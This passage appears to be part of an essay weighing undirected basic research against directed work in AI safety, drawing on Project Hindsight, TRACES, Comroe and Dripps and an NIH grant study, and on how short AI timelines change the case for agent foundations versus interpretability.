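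Another commenter asked whether open-ended curiosity had caused humanity's present trouble, since it was the main driver of AI progress for decades. The commenter suspected that even some of their own interests, such as early cryptocurrency, had done net harm. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside during the rise of deep learning to pursue results that were easier to measure. He admitted that such an explanation is easy to fit to the past. He proposed checking whether researchers had avoided deep learning because it offered little insight into cognition, but he had not done so.

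The commenter's question exposes a tension in Ngo's position, because if nobody can foresee what a breakthrough will make possible, nobody can foresee its harmful uses either. For example, a theory that explains how agents reason might help people build more capable ones. Unpredictability is a fair reason not to demand a list of benefits, but it can't support the claim that the work is robustly good. Ngo needs a separate argument for that claim, and the one he has offered relies on the aims and integrity of the people doing the work.

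The DeepMind team agreed that some fraction of the field should pursue basic science, though its members disagreed about how large a fraction. They expected such work to be over-represented relative to its value, because many researchers enjoy it most, and they thought the next researcher to choose a project should lean towards practical tasks. Ngo had conceded something similar in 2023, when he said that people were probably giving interpretability too much weight, judging by the number of junior researchers working on it. Both sides therefore want a mixture but disagree about which part is currently too small, and neither gave a count of the whole field.

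### Four attempts to count

Historians of science can find a famous example for either side, but a few studies have tried to count instead. In the 1960s, the US Defense Department wanted to know what it was getting for its research money, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) traced new weapons back to the research behind them. The National Science Foundation, which funds research without a practical mission, sponsored a rival study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps (1976) did something similar for medicine. Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) worked forward from National Institutes of Health (NIH) research grants to later patents.

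| Study | Starting point | What it traced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapon systems and other major pieces of military equipment | 710 research events since the Second World War | 61% were aimed at a specific system requirement; about 0.3% were undirected science |
| TRACES | Magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation | Key events, some from as early as the 1850s | About 70% came from research with no practical mission |
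| Comroe and Dripps | Ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease | 529 key articles | 41% reported work that had no clinical aim at the time |
| Li, Azoulay and Sampat | About 365,000 NIH grants over 27 years | Patents, and the articles they cite | About 10% of grants led directly to a patent; about 30% produced an article that a patent later cited |

Taken at face value, the findings suggest that undirected research contributed almost nothing to weapons but most of what mattered for video recorders. Differences in method explain much of this contrast.

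Project Hindsight compared each weapon with an older one that did roughly the same job, and counted only the science and technology that the older one lacked. If both the old radar and the new one depended on Maxwell's equations, the equations didn't count. The investigators also looked only at contributions made after the war. They found that research aimed at a particular problem reached a weapon about nine years after somebody had the idea, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. A study of weapons from the 1950s and 1960s that goes back only to 1945 will miss much of the research that takes that long.

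TRACES looked much further back and found that research without a mission was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. This is compatible with the Pentagon's result, because a 20-year window would miss most of that peak. The history of magnetic ferrites, which early computers used for memory, begins with crystal chemistry unrelated to computers.

But a long window favours undirected research almost automatically. Nobody in the 1850s could have been aiming at a video recorder. The further back you trace the research behind any invention, the less of it was aimed at that invention, so you can raise the undirected share by starting earlier. The choice of subject also matters, because a missile that improves on last decade's missile probably needs fewer new principles than the first electron microscope did. Each study's result also suited the institution that funded it.

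The Defense Department was more careful about its conclusions than many people who cited them. The final report warns against drawing conclusions about the value of science as a whole. It doubts that someone who merely wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics. In its view, a major benefit of undirected research came through education, since engineers learn Newton's and Maxwell's laws as students. Each team had only about three months per system. The teams typically found 100 to 150 contributions to a system, but they documented only 710 events in total, or about 36 per system.

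Comroe and Dripps found that 41% of the key articles had no clinical aim, which is the most quoted figure in defence of basic research. The other 59% did have one. About 62% of the articles counted as basic research, so a good deal of the basic work had some connection to a disease at the time. Basic research is therefore a different category from research without a planned use, and Ngo's argument depends on research without a planned use.

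### What tracing back from a success leaves out

Three of the four studies begin with something that worked. They can estimate how many of the important events came from undirected research, but not how much undirected research led to an important event, which is what a funder needs to know.

Suppose a study traces an invention to 100 key events, 70 from undirected projects and 30 from directed ones. Here are two hypothetical histories that would both produce this result.

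| | Undirected projects | Share that mattered | Directed projects | Share that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 700 | 10% | 600 | 5% |
| History B | 14,000 | 0.5% | 600 | 5% |

An undirected project is twice as likely to matter as a directed one in history A and a tenth as likely in history B. The study reports 70% in both cases because it starts from inventions and leaves out projects that led to none. Hindsight's tiny share for undirected science has the same problem, since that share would be a much better return if the science had cost almost nothing. Ngo's examples show the problem most clearly, because he chose them from the greatest successes in history.

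Li, Azoulay and Sampat avoid it by starting with the grants, so their sample includes the unsuccessful ones. About 70% of the grants produced no article that a patent cited. They also found no systematic relationship between how basic or applied a grant was and whether a patent later cited its results. This is the best evidence of the four against rejecting research merely because its use is indirect.

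The study also has limits. A patent that cites an article is a weak sign that anybody's health improved, and the later grants had less time to collect citations. Reviewers at an agency with a mission to improve health had approved every grant in the sample, so the study compares basic and applied work that had passed a loose test of relevance. It can't show how projects would have done if the agency had required no connection to health.

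### Knowing who needs the result

Project Hindsight's investigators didn't think a specific application was enough to predict whether people would use a piece of research. It seemed more important that the scientist knew which engineers needed the knowledge and that the engineers knew which scientist was working on the problem. This finding is more useful for designing a test than the project's percentages.

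They singled out four bodies of work that many of the weapons relied on, in information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistor technology. Most of this work was independent of any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew in detail what was holding design engineers back. They could easily have described the kind of engineer who needed their results, though not which missile would use them. This is close to the looser form of the decision test, in which a researcher names a type of decision and the kind of person who makes it.

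Congress chose a stricter test at about the same time. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* quotes a section that barred the Defense Department from funding any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The Pentagon had to review all its active projects and end those that failed the test. Early work on information theory might well have failed because it lacked a specific military use. A year later, Congress changed the requirement to a "potential relationship" in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense, which excludes very little. Neither version required the scientist to know anyone who needed the answer.

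The Pentagon also found that several important contributions came from people outside the circle of recognised experts. In the cases the investigators examined, the scientist's peers knew about the idea but disagreed about its merit. The scientist left the group, found funding elsewhere and turned out to be right. The investigators concluded that every field needs more than one source of funding. These were again cases that ended well, and plenty of people who leave their peers are wrong, but a single panel applying one strict test would have stopped all of these contributions.

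So the evidence supports exempting some research from having to name an application, a customer or a date, but not from every question. An exemption from the tests also doesn't make a relevance claim true. A mathematician can honestly apply for money to study logical uncertainty because it is a deep problem and somebody should understand it. If the application also says that the work will reduce the risk from AI, readers are entitled to ask how, and pointing out that Newton couldn't have said how his work would be used doesn't answer them.

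### When there may not be 30 years

Weapons research and medicine could wait for results, but many people in AI safety think that dangerous systems may arrive within a decade. If undirected research takes 20 years or more to become useful, as past delays suggest, most of what begins now will be too late.

Suppose a directed result is worth 1 if people use it in time, and an undirected one is worth 5 because breakthroughs are larger. If powerful AI is ten years away, and 60% of useful directed results and 10% of undirected ones arrive in time, the expected values are 0.6 and 0.5, so directed work is slightly better. If powerful AI is 30 years away, the chances might be 80% and 60%, which gives expected values of 0.8 and 3, so undirected work is far better. These numbers are invented, but they show that two people who agree about the history of science can still disagree about what to fund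 because one expects powerful AI 20 years sooner.

The old delays between research and its use may not apply to AI, because nobody has to build a factory to use a new way of reading or steering a model. Anthropic used steering to check Sonnet 4.5's test results only a few years after researchers had developed it for language models. AI assistants may also shorten the path from a theorem to an experiment. Both advantages help interpretability more than agent foundations, because theorists still have to connect their definitions to real networks, and that step has no obvious shortcut. If an unfinished theory is nearly useless, a deadline that arrives halfway through would also leave the work with almost no value.

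A defender of agent foundations could answer that the deadline makes theory more important. Soares argues that if the first serious mistake could be the last, people can't learn by trial and error, as rocket engineers did, and need to understand the system beforehand. This argument would be strong if the theory were likely to be ready in time. Otherwise, it supports delaying the dangerous systems at least as much as it supports working on the theory.

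Some foundational problems can pass the looser test even on a short schedule. AI systems are beginning to help develop their successors, and the people who approve that work will need to know whether a successor will keep the same goals. A researcher on tiling agents could write: "I want to find out when it is possible to guarantee that a successor will keep the same goals. If it is impossible for systems that learn as today's do, developers should not let a model train its successor without independent checks. My work won't help them if we can't identify anything in a neural network that behaves like a goal." The researcher doesn't have to know which company will ask for the guarantee or foresee the theorem's other uses.
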